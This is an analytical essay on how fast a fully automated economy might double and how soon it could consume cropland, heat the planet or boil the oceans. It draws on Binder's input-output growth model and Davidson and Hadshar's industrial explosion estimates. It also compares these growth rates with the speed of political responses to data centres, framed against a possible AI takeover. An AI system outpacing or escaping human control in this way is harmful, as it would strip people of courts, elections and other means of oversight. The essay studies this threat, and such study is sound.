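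- Near Boulder City, Nevada, a developer facing opposition on city land got federal approval to build on land next door. An appeals board halted that approval in September, and the federal agency is reviewing it again, as KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) describes.
- The governor of Texas paused permits in September, but an automated system kept issuing them for another month. After he lost the November election, his office told the regulator to resume. It has since approved a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

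Even long statewide pauses might not change much. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that if the pauses lasted another year, the US would have about 170 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and would make up most of the difference in 2030. Slow construction delays far more projects than the pauses do. For example, the transformers that connect power plants to the grid are in short supply and take more than three years to arrive on average, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026).

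Opponents may do better against later projects. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts 62 gigawatts of new capacity in 2028, and builders haven't started on most of it. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) calculates that share from all planned capacity. Few of these governors want to stop the build-out permanently, though. Most of the winning candidates in Rystad Energy's analysis campaigned on making data centres pay for their share of the grid.

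People controlled many individual data centre sites but not the total. They had courts, elections and companies that obeyed the law, all of which they would lack after an AI takeover. But many Americans want the jobs and tax revenue from data centres, and they would probably accept much stricter limits if the centres threatened their lives.

The political response was fast by ordinary standards. In New Mexico, colleagues told the legislators who proposed a statewide pause in July that it was "dead on arrival". By September the Democrat who went on to win the governorship had adopted the idea, and she has promised to order a pause on her first day in office, as KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports. The order would come about six months after the proposal. The table shows how much an industry would grow, at different doubling times, in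 the time that three of these responses took or will take.

| Response | Doubles every year | Doubles every three months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Brunswick rejects one project (two weeks) | 1.03 times as large | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| New Mexico goes from proposal to pause (six months) | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| Denver writes new rules during its pause (one year) | 2 times | 16 times | About 4,100 times |

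If industry doubled every year, people who reacted as quickly as New Mexico's politicians could still act while it was a similar size. If it doubled every month, they would need to act as quickly as New Brunswick did, and to do so in every country where the industry could build.

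## How fast could an automated economy grow?

Estimates of how quickly fully automated industry could double in size range from a week or two to a few years. The shortest assume technology nobody has yet built at scale, while the longest assume today's factories with robots in place of workers. All of them assume that industry would grow much faster if it could manufacture its own workforce.

### Why growth waits on workers

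A company that opens a second factory has to find people to run it. Builders can put up a factory in a year or two, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up, so if companies built factories as fast as they could, most would stand idle. Binder says this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment, which leaves little for expansion.

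Standard economic theory expects growth in rich countries to depend on new ideas, which let the same number of people produce more. If factories could also make machines that do the workers' jobs, the economy could grow without new ideas. The pace would depend on how long the machines take to produce the equivalent of themselves.

Robot labour would also have to be cheap. The first part of Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) considers a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. If it worked almost around the clock, it would repay its cost in about six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $30,000 price assumes they are mass-produced like cars. But even a $300,000 robot would repay its cost in just over a year.

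### Robots that build robots

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought divide this kind of growth into three stages. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

At first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and telling each person what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers who move into manual jobs. These gains probably overlap, because well-run companies tend to have productive workers already, so tenfold seems generous. The gain is also one-off, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

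Robot factories then take over the remaining physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories can do this collectively, so no single robot has to copy itself. Eventually nanotechnology (machines that build things at the atomic scale) replaces ordinary factories, because small objects generally take less time to build than large ones.

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long a doubling would take if robots built robots using current physical technology and plentiful AI. Both are about one year, and one uses figures for American manufacturing. They imagine humanoid robots that get no human help and have to build their factories from scratch. Real robots would have human help and could move into existing factories, so they might multiply faster at first.

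Davidson and Hadshar also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. This is weaker support than it seems, because those industries could draw workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy, which an entire economy can't do. At the end of their appendix, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", but their next calculation uses one year.

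Davidson and Hadshar then argue that growth would accelerate. Goods usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, and if robots took half as much work to make, they could multiply twice as fast. Across the American economy, costs have halved about every three doublings of cumulative research spending. In chemicals, halving costs has taken between one and ten doublings of production. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at one doubling but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five.

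The table shows what this range would mean if the first doubling took a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for industry to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|
| No acceleration | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Unless robots improve as quickly as ARK Invest suggests, acceleration shortens the first hundredfold increase by only one or two years. The initial doubling time matters more. With an initial doubling time of three years instead of one, hundredfold growth would take 14 years even if the doubling time halved after every three doublings.

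Acceleration matters far more later on. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That is around a billion times as many humanoid robots as companies have ever made. If the robots' doubling time kept falling until there were that many, Davidson and Hadshar calculate that it would end up at a few days on the slowest learning curve, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fastest. An industrial economy could not double in under a second, so at least the fastest curve must stop holding before then. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that factories or other equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots and hold back the rest of the economy.

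Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a check on how fast robots could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things with brains can multiply that fast. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Machines might copy themselves faster than animals do, because evolution did not optimize animals purely for fast reproduction. But a fruit fly also has a much easier task than an economy, since it eats food that other organisms have already made, while an economy has to mine copper, smelt it and run cables to power stations. The fruit fly shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how fast an economy could copy itself.

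### A maximum growth rate from today's industries

Binder uses much more data, including the input-output tables that the American government publishes every few years, which record what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables record how much equipment each industry has and how fast that equipment wears out. Together they show how quickly industry could grow if it reinvested all of its output.

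Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel and machines. Making $1 of machines uses 50 cents of steel. A steel mill needs $2 of machines for every $1 of steel it makes a year, and a machine factory needs $1 of machines for every $1 of machines it makes a year. Machines wear out at 10% a year, and robots do all the work for free.

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs:

- $100 of machines in the machine factories
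- $50 of steel, which takes another $100 of machines in the steel mills

It therefore has $200 worth of machines and builds another $100 worth each year. Of the new machines, $20 worth replace worn-out ones and $80 worth add to the stock, so the economy grows by 40% a year. With continuous growth, it doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1.7 years. No other division of the machines between the two industries could sustain faster growth.

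With many industries, the same accounting becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment it needs. The largest *g* that solves the equation with positive outputs is the maximum growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

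Binder solves it for 398 American industries and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs the computers that do the mental work. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. "Emergency" means that every plant runs day and night, as in a war, but still stops for maintenance.

| Added assumption | Doubling time, current operation | Doubling time, emergency operation |
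|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of replacing workers with robots and AI barely slows growth. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would still double in 2.1 years under current operation. This isn't a very demanding test, because the estimate Binder uses for the human brain's computing power could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times as high could slow growth substantially, but doubts they would stay that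 high for long.

Binder also ran the free-labour calculation for 17 other rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, doubling times range from 1.0 years in Finland and France to 1.8 years in Germany. Short doubling times are therefore not unique to the United States, though every country's figure depends on the same method.

 

### Ore, oil and building time

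Fast growth would force miners to dig poorer ore. The copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1% copper, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

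Needing more equipment to mine metals hardly affects the growth rate, because mining is a small part of industry. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much equipment, the economy would take only about a week longer to double. Manufacturers could also switch from copper to aluminium for most wiring.

Oil is a more serious problem. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain, so oil could not support an economy five times as large with current technology. Under emergency operation, industry would double in 1.5 years instead of 0.9 if it ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs forecast for 2030. With nuclear power, doubling would take 1.4 years.

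Binder's 2.2-year figure includes only a milder penalty for replacing fossil fuels. If construction delays and consumption slowed a solar economy by the same proportions, it would take about 3.4 years to double. This rough calculation suggests that 2.2 years is optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels early.

Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources won't hold growth back, since shortages have never capped economic growth before. But earlier growth was slow enough that people had decades to find substitutes and open mines. An economy that doubles every year would have to do both much faster.

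Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a simple model. Suppose machines could add a fraction *r* to their own number each year, but each new machine takes *τ* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

If *r* is 0.8, the number of machines doubles in 0.9 years without a construction delay and in 1.2 years with a six-month delay. Doubling the machines' productivity cuts the doubling time to 0.4 years without a delay, but only to 0.7 years with one. Further productivity gains shorten the doubling time less and less unless construction also gets faster.

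Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay before they are put to use is only about half the building time. Binder finds that under emergency operation the economy would double in 1.5 years, before accounting for consumption, even if the average delay were two years for buildings and six months for equipment.

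The faster scenarios in the series leave out permits and also queues for equipment such as transformers, the latter on the grounds that a queue isn't building time. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that has had time to build more transformer factories, but much less so for the first few years, when everyone would want transformers at once.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at the maximum rate. Suppose the two-industry economy still had $200 of machines, but $150 of them were in steel mills and only $50 in machine factories. It could make $50 of machines a year, and $20 of those would replace machines that wore out. It would grow by 15% a year instead of 40% until it had built enough machine factories to restore the balance.

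The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for 71 American industries, with consumption fixed at today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment.

| Utilities output compared with today | Current operation | Emergency operation |
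|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times start from full automation and ignore construction delays. If the economy runs in emergency operation, reinvests half its output and faces a six-month construction delay, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. A surge in machine-building would therefore be a much earlier warning than a surge in electricity use.

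Binder also considers investors who set up a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of the economy's output each year, total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve if they put in 0.1%. Cutting the investment by more than 99% therefore delays the doubling by only about seven years, so a limit on automated industry would have to be nearly complete to give people much more time to adapt.

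The transition could be slower than this if investors hesitated or the first robot builders were clumsy. It could also be faster, because companies might have automated a lot of production before AI could do everything.

### Faster methods and the energy limit

A robot economy would differ from today's, partly because robots don't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. If the economy doubled every year, it would also make little sense to build a machine to last 30 years, since the economy would be a billion times as large by the time the machine wore out. Some older methods might return. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less equipment than it does now, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, before accounting for consumption. The savings from removing offices are fairly certain,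 but those from less durable equipment are much less certain.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much further better technology could speed up growth. It considers energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The number of such panels could not double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else limited production, and an economy that relied on them could not keep doubling faster than that.

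Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a system that lasts only one year. Robots roll out thin plastic solar films and staple them to the ground, and batteries that rust and un-rust iron store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to build everything, Binder finds that the system could double in 16 days at best. Other versions range from 9 to 23 days.

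The design depends on several things that don't exist yet:

- abundant robot labour, and factories close together with almost no waiting between steps
- solar cells made from two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that companies don't yet use this way at scale
- a battery catalyst that lasts a year, when researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours
- very light factories, which Binder sized with the help of an AI model

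Even with a twelve-day delivery delay at every link in the supply chain, the limit stays between about ten days and a month. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

But this is a limit on power systems, and other industries could easily be slower. Binder finds that, with current technology, free energy would cut the economy's minimum doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. To double in weeks, the economy would need similar improvements in nearly everything it makes, including robots and computer chips, whose supply chains are much longer. Binder thinks these could well be the tighter limit but doesn't estimate how fast they could grow.

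### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder describes the one-year doubling time as both a maximum growth rate and a conservative estimate. It is a maximum for today's production methods because it assumes that someone directs every industry towards growth and wastes nothing. It is conservative because it assumes that technology stops improving after robots replace workers. Real growth could be slower or faster, depending on whether better technology outweighs worse coordination.

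Estimates of how long utilities would take to grow 100-fold after full automation still vary very widely. It would take about nine years with emergency operation and consumption fixed at today's level. It would take about 17 years with half of output reinvested, a six-month delay and later doublings of 2.3 years each, and three and a half months at the 16-day energy limit. The first two figures are much better guides to the early years than the third because they rest on data from real factories.

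Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year agrees with Binder's, but the two aren't fully independent, because both start from present-day manufacturing and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. If permits or missing skills slowed real factories, both estimates would be too short.

Neither estimate includes the probability that any of this happens. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, and writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, but that the claim that it never will is about technology rather than economics.

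## How soon would that growth alter land, air and oceans?

If industry doubled every year, it could take over the world's cropland or double humanity's total carbon emissions in about five years. Which happens first depends mainly on where industry gets its energy, because fusion and fission release new heat, solar panels take up land, and fossil fuels add carbon dioxide. Reducing the oxygen in the air would take much longer, and boiling the oceans would take even longer than that.

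The calculations below compare three doubling times for industry. One year is roughly what Binder and *the industrial explosion* estimate for a fully automated economy, two years allows for delays, and 23 years corresponds to growth of 3% a year. All three calculations assume that energy use grows as fast as industry. Years are counted from when this growth begins, which may be long after today. The first doubling of power supply would probably take longer than later ones.

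Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules (633 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 20 TW comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) gets the same figure from 2022 data and compares it with 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases. Waste heat is therefore a tiny part of global warming today, though it already warms some large cities noticeably.

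If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre, about the same as the forcing from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. This would take 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years if energy use doubled every year. The planet would eventually warm by about 2.5 to 4 °C. People would probably notice the warming sooner on land, where most factories and power plants would be. Averaged over land alone, the waste heat would be about 13 watts per square metre.

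Not every energy source could supply that much heat. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the known uranium, used in today's reactors, would power the world for only about nine years at today's rate of energy use. Fossil fuels hold over a hundred times as much energy, but burning them would also add carbon dioxide to the air. Fusion has by far the most fuel, because the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium combined.

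But fusion isn't yet a commercial source of power. Binder expects large nuclear plants to take too long to build to support very fast growth, and fusion plants to take even longer. Waste heat is therefore a serious danger mainly if AI helps engineers build large numbers of fusion plants or much more efficient fission reactors.

### Why solar power adds less heat

A solar panel turns some sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat when a factory uses it, but most of that light would have heated the ground anyway. The planet gains extra heat only when a panel absorbs light that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore call solar-powered computing "thermodynamically safe".

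Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar panels that convert all the light they absorb would add at most 0.3 joules of heat for every joule they supply, because the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. They note that real panels would add more heat.

If 100 joules of sunlight fall on a field, the field might reflect 20 of them, while a solar panel there might reflect 10 and produce 20 joules of electricity. The planet would absorb 10 more joules with the panel, so each joule of electricity would add half a joule of heat. Bright desert sand might reflect 40 joules, so each joule of electricity from a panel there would add 1.5 joules of heat. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three joules of heat for each joule of electricity. In these examples, solar power would therefore add between a sixth and a half as much heat as nuclear power.

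The extra heat from solar power on the ground also has a limit, because land is limited. If panels covered all of it and absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight, they would add about 6 watts per square metre. Nuclear plants supplying the same electricity would add about 35, and their heat could keep rising as more were built. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down would also avoid the land limit, since that light would otherwise have missed the Earth.

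### How much waste heat is too much?

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from waste heat with a simple formula:

Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here *Q* is waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins. The fourth root appears because the heat a planet loses to space rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so it takes a lot of extra heat to warm the planet a little.

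According to the formula, if energy use grew by 1% a year from today's level, warming would reach 6 °C in about 630 years and 42 °C in about 840. Some ecological models suggest that 6 °C of warming could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 42 °C, the upper atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet starts to lose its water to space.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so it underestimates the eventual warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of the waste heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming in those regions, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

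Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They apply that rate to all energy use from the start, although AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They don't expect AI's demand to match all other demand until around 2050, so the 67 years should start closer to then. They also leave out the greenhouse effect, which would roughly halve the heat needed but bring the date forward by only one doubling time, or about five years.

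In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas set a much lower limit, estimating that machines could safely release at most about 1,000 TW of heat. He also mentions speculation that 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps. For ten billion people, 1,000 TW is 100 kilowatts each, roughly 40 times what the average person uses now. Spread over the Earth's surface, it is only 2 watts per square metre, less than people have already added with greenhouse gases, so the limit is meant to protect the climate rather than to keep people alive.

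| Limit on waste heat | Energy use compared with today | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's safe limit | 50 times | 5.6 years | 11 years | 130 years |
| Same forcing as doubled carbon dioxide | 100 times | 6.6 years | 13 years | 153 years |
| 6 °C of warming by Balbi and Lingam's formula | 510 times | 9 years | 18 years | 207 years |
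| 42 °C of warming by the same formula | 4,300 times | 12 years | 24 years | 278 years |
| Boiling point, from Nachtrieb and Smith | 22,000 times | 14 years | 29 years | 332 years |

The last limit allows 440 times as much energy use as the first, but at yearly doubling it arrives only nine years later.

Balbi and Lingam mention blocking sunlight as a possible way to offset some of the heat. Blocking about 2% of sunlight would cancel the heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use. But the amount blocked would have to double each time energy use did, and after six more doublings even blocking all sunlight wouldn't be enough. Freitas rejects orbital sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis.

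### Machines that eat the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) examines a far faster scenario, in which microscopic robots turn plants and animals into copies of themselves. He calculates that a robot that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory consume the whole biosphere in about two hours. But building the robots would release around 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, so they would have to copy themselves more slowly to avoid burning their food.

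If the robots kept the warming to about 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to finish. If they let the average surface temperature reach 27 °C, the final doubling would take about four months, and at 100 °C it would take about 12 days. Freitas concludes that the heat would reveal the robots early enough for people to stop them.

The heat limit depends on the robots' design and on where the heat goes. If their chemistry wasted a thousandth as much energy, they could finish a thousand times as fast. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, also questions whether all of the heat would make the robots run hotter and so limit their spread. Freitas had already answered a similar point by arguing that air insulates so well that most of the heat would stay near the robots rather than reaching the sea.

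Even if Freitas is right, 20 months is very little time to adapt. It might be enough to find and destroy the robots, but if that failed, people would have to replace the entire food supply.

### How the ocean delays warming

The planet takes time to warm because the sea absorbs most of the added heat. By Freitas's figures, warming the whole ocean by 1 °C takes about 6 × 10²⁴ joules, over 1,000 times as much as warming the atmosphere by the same amount. The surface responds sooner than this suggests because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. A follow-up, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), uses 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree for the part that matters on human timescales. At that value, a constant 4 watts per square metre of heating would warm the surface by at most 1.4 °C in the first decade.

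If the heating keeps doubling, the warming settles into a simple pattern:

Δ*T* = *F* / (*λ* + 0.69 × *C*/*D*)

*F* is the heating in watts per square metre and *D* is the doubling time in years. *λ* is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree it warms, about 1.3 watts per square metre if doubling carbon dioxide causes 3 °C of warming. *C* is the heat capacity, about 30 in matching units.

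The second term accounts for the heat the ocean stores. If energy use doubles every year, this storage makes the warming at any moment about 17 times smaller than it would be if the ocean stored no heat. But the heating grows 17-fold in about four doublings, so the ocean delays the warming by about four years. The delay is about six years if energy use doubles every two years, and 17 years if it doubles every 23.

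The delay is probably shorter than four years. That estimate uses a heat capacity derived from decades of slow warming, during which heat had time to sink. Much less of the ocean would absorb heat from a sudden change. If only the top 70 metres warmed, the delay would be about two years. Land would also heat up before the sea.

Waste heat alone would warm the planet by 6 °C after roughly 10 to 12 years of yearly doubling, taking feedbacks and the ocean into account. Balbi and Lingam's formula leaves out both effects but gives a similar figure of nine years, because feedbacks speed up the warming and the ocean slows it down. Warming would reach 13 °C only about one year after it reached 6 °C, though some land would probably still be habitable at 13 °C.

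### Testing the 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu's follow-up warns that heat building up on Earth will cross critical ecological thresholds in "less than 6.5 years", and proposes treating heat from AI as a new planetary boundary. It assumes that the planet can warm by another 0.3 °C before reaching the 1.5 °C mark, and calculates how long that would take:

- The remaining margin is 0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, or about 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
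- The Earth gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
- Dividing the first by the second gives 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but almost none of the heat it counts comes from AI. The yearly gain is the Earth's whole energy imbalance, 1.36 watts per square metre, which mostly comes from greenhouse gases. Waste heat from all human activity is 0.04 watts per square metre, about 3% of that. At today's rate, this waste heat would take about 220 years to use up the margin, even if none of it escaped to space. If AI accounted for 1.5% of all energy use, far more than its actual share, its heat alone would take about 15,000 years. Zhu and Zhu themselves call AI's heat "currently a minor factor".

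They also suggest that unrestrained AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to start immediately releasing an average of 10 to 20 times as much heat as humanity does now.

The countdown isn't a reliable climate forecast either. It implies warming of 0.46 °C per decade, but the measured rate is 0.27 °C. Its date is close to other estimates for reaching 1.5 °C only because it also overstates how much warming is left before that level, at 0.3 °C instead of 0.13 °C. The paper also assumes that ecosystems will collapse worldwide at 1.5 °C, which isn't known to be true.

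### Land

An economy that ran on solar power would avoid most of the waste heat but need a lot of land. Binder's table in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives about 6,000 TW from solar panels on all the world's land, or about 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, supplying today's 20 TW would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Panels would cover all land after energy use had doubled just over eight times.

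Farmland could disappear well before that. The blog post *What does it look like when growth hits physical limits?* (2026) cites Our World in Data's estimate that people use nearly 5 billion of the 13 billion hectares of ice-free land. Almost all of this is farmland, of which about a third, or 1.6 billion hectares, grows crops and the rest is mostly pasture.

When farmers would lose their land depends on where companies put the panels.

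| Where the panels go | Solar power at that point | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On cropland first, until it is all gone | 640 TW | 5 years | 10 years | 115 years |
| Evenly across ice-free land, until half of farmland is gone | 2,600 TW | 7 years | 14 years | 161 years |
| On land that people don't use, until only farmland is left | 3,200 TW | 7.3 years | 15 years | 168 years |
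| On all ice-free land | 5,200 TW | 8 years | 16 years | 184 years |

The third case is the best for farmers, but they would have little warning. If solar power doubled every year, farms could remain untouched for more than seven years and then disappear in about eight months. If it doubled every 23 years, the same loss would take 16 years.

Companies probably wouldn't put panels on cropland first, because deserts are sunny and cheap. But farmland is flat, already cleared and close to roads and ports, and short power lines matter a great deal when growth is fast. Crops can grow between widely spaced panels, though this arrangement would supply less power per hectare. Governments could also ban solar panels on cropland. Up to about 3,200 TW, a ban wouldn't reduce the amount of power the owners could generate, so it seems one of the easier protections to agree on early.

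Metals might run short before land does. Binder expects tin to become scarce at around 1,000 TW and copper only once panels cover most land. But the same table lists known copper resources of 1,500 million tonnes, which panels would use up at about 1,700 TW, while covering less than a third of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, so a shortage would more likely slow the panels' spread than stop it.

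### Carbon

Fossil fuels need far less land than solar panels, and Binder estimates that they would also let industry grow faster. Anyone racing a rival would therefore be tempted to burn them first.

People emit roughly 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and have emitted about 2,600 billion since 1850. If emissions doubled every year, they would be 84 billion tonnes next year, then 168, 336, 672 and 1,344 billion. Emissions over those five years would total about 2,600 billion tonnes, as much as in the previous 175 years. If emissions rose smoothly instead of jumping once a year, emitting that much would take five and a half years. It would take nine years if emissions doubled every two years, and 35 years if they doubled every 23.

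The first 2,600 billion tonnes came with 1.37 °C of warming. Another 2,600 billion tonnes would probably add a little over 1 °C, much of it after the five years ended.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, but machines give off waste heat only while they run, so when growth is slow, carbon dioxide becomes a problem much sooner. To add another 4 watts per square metre, carbon dioxide would have to double from today's 427 parts per million to about 850. If half of emissions stayed in the air, as they do now, this would take about 6,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

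| Time to add 4 watts per square metre | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 7 years | 12 years | 58 years |
| Waste heat | 7 years | 13 years | 153 years |

Climate forecasts can ignore waste heat because the economy grows slowly. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would warm the planet as much as carbon dioxide does in less than a decade, and an economy that burned fossil fuels would have to deal with both.

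The supply of extractable fossil carbon limits carbon dioxide emissions, though. If fossil fuel use doubled every year, industry would burn all three trillion tonnes in less than eight years. The carbon dioxide would add about 9 watts per square metre to today's forcing. The planet would initially warm by at least 3 °C per decade, over ten times as fast as now. Total warming would most likely be about 7 °C. Binder's table lists fossil carbon resources of 7.5 trillion tonnes or more, but much of this may be too difficult to extract.

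### Oxygen

Running out of oxygen is one of the least likely dangers. By Freitas's figures, the atmosphere holds about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth would use only 0.5% of it. Burning all the extractable fossil fuel would use about another 1%.

People can cope with far larger losses than that. Hundreds of thousands of people live at around 4,000 metres in El Alto, Bolivia, where a breath contains roughly 40% less oxygen than at sea level. Fires and engines use about 40 billion tonnes of oxygen a year. At that rate, even if plants replaced none of it, a breath at sea level would take about 11,000 years to contain as little oxygen as one in El Alto does now.

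If the burning doubled every year and the fuel never ran out, it would take 13 years. But the fuel would run out after about eight years, with almost 99% of the oxygen left. Most rock and ore has already combined with oxygen, so there is little else to burn. An industry could still remove oxygen in other ways, such as by locking it up in some material, but whoever ran it would have to want that result or not care about an enormous side effect.

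### Boiling the oceans

The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average temperature of around 4 °C. Heating the water to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules per kilogram, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling the oceans away would therefore take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. The steam would raise the air pressure and therefore the boiling point, but this wouldn't change the total much.

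The Earth absorbs about 3.8 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, and boiling the oceans would take about a thousand years' worth of that energy. To boil them in a decade, industry would need roughly 100 times the power the Earth absorbs from sunlight, or more than 600,000 times the power people use now.

Fossil fuels and uranium together hold about one six-thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. Fusing the oceans' deuterium would release enough energy to boil them about 4,000 times over, and sunlight collected in space could also supply enough. The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore requires fusion, or something equally powerful, to boil the oceans.

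If fusion power doubled every year from today's total energy use, the oceans would boil after about 22 years. With a two-year doubling time it would take 42 years, and with a 23-year doubling time, about 400 years. Everyone without artificial cooling would die long before the oceans boiled. With yearly doubling, the planet would be 13 °C warmer about ten years before that point, when industry had released less than 1% of the heat needed to boil the oceans.

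### Which change comes first?

| Change | Energy source | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels replace all cropland, if companies use it first | Solar | 5 years | 10 years | 115 years |
| New carbon emissions equal all those since 1850 | Fossil fuels | 5.5 years | 9 years | 35 years |
| Waste heat matches doubled carbon dioxide | Fusion, fission or fossil fuels | 7 years | 13 years | 153 years |
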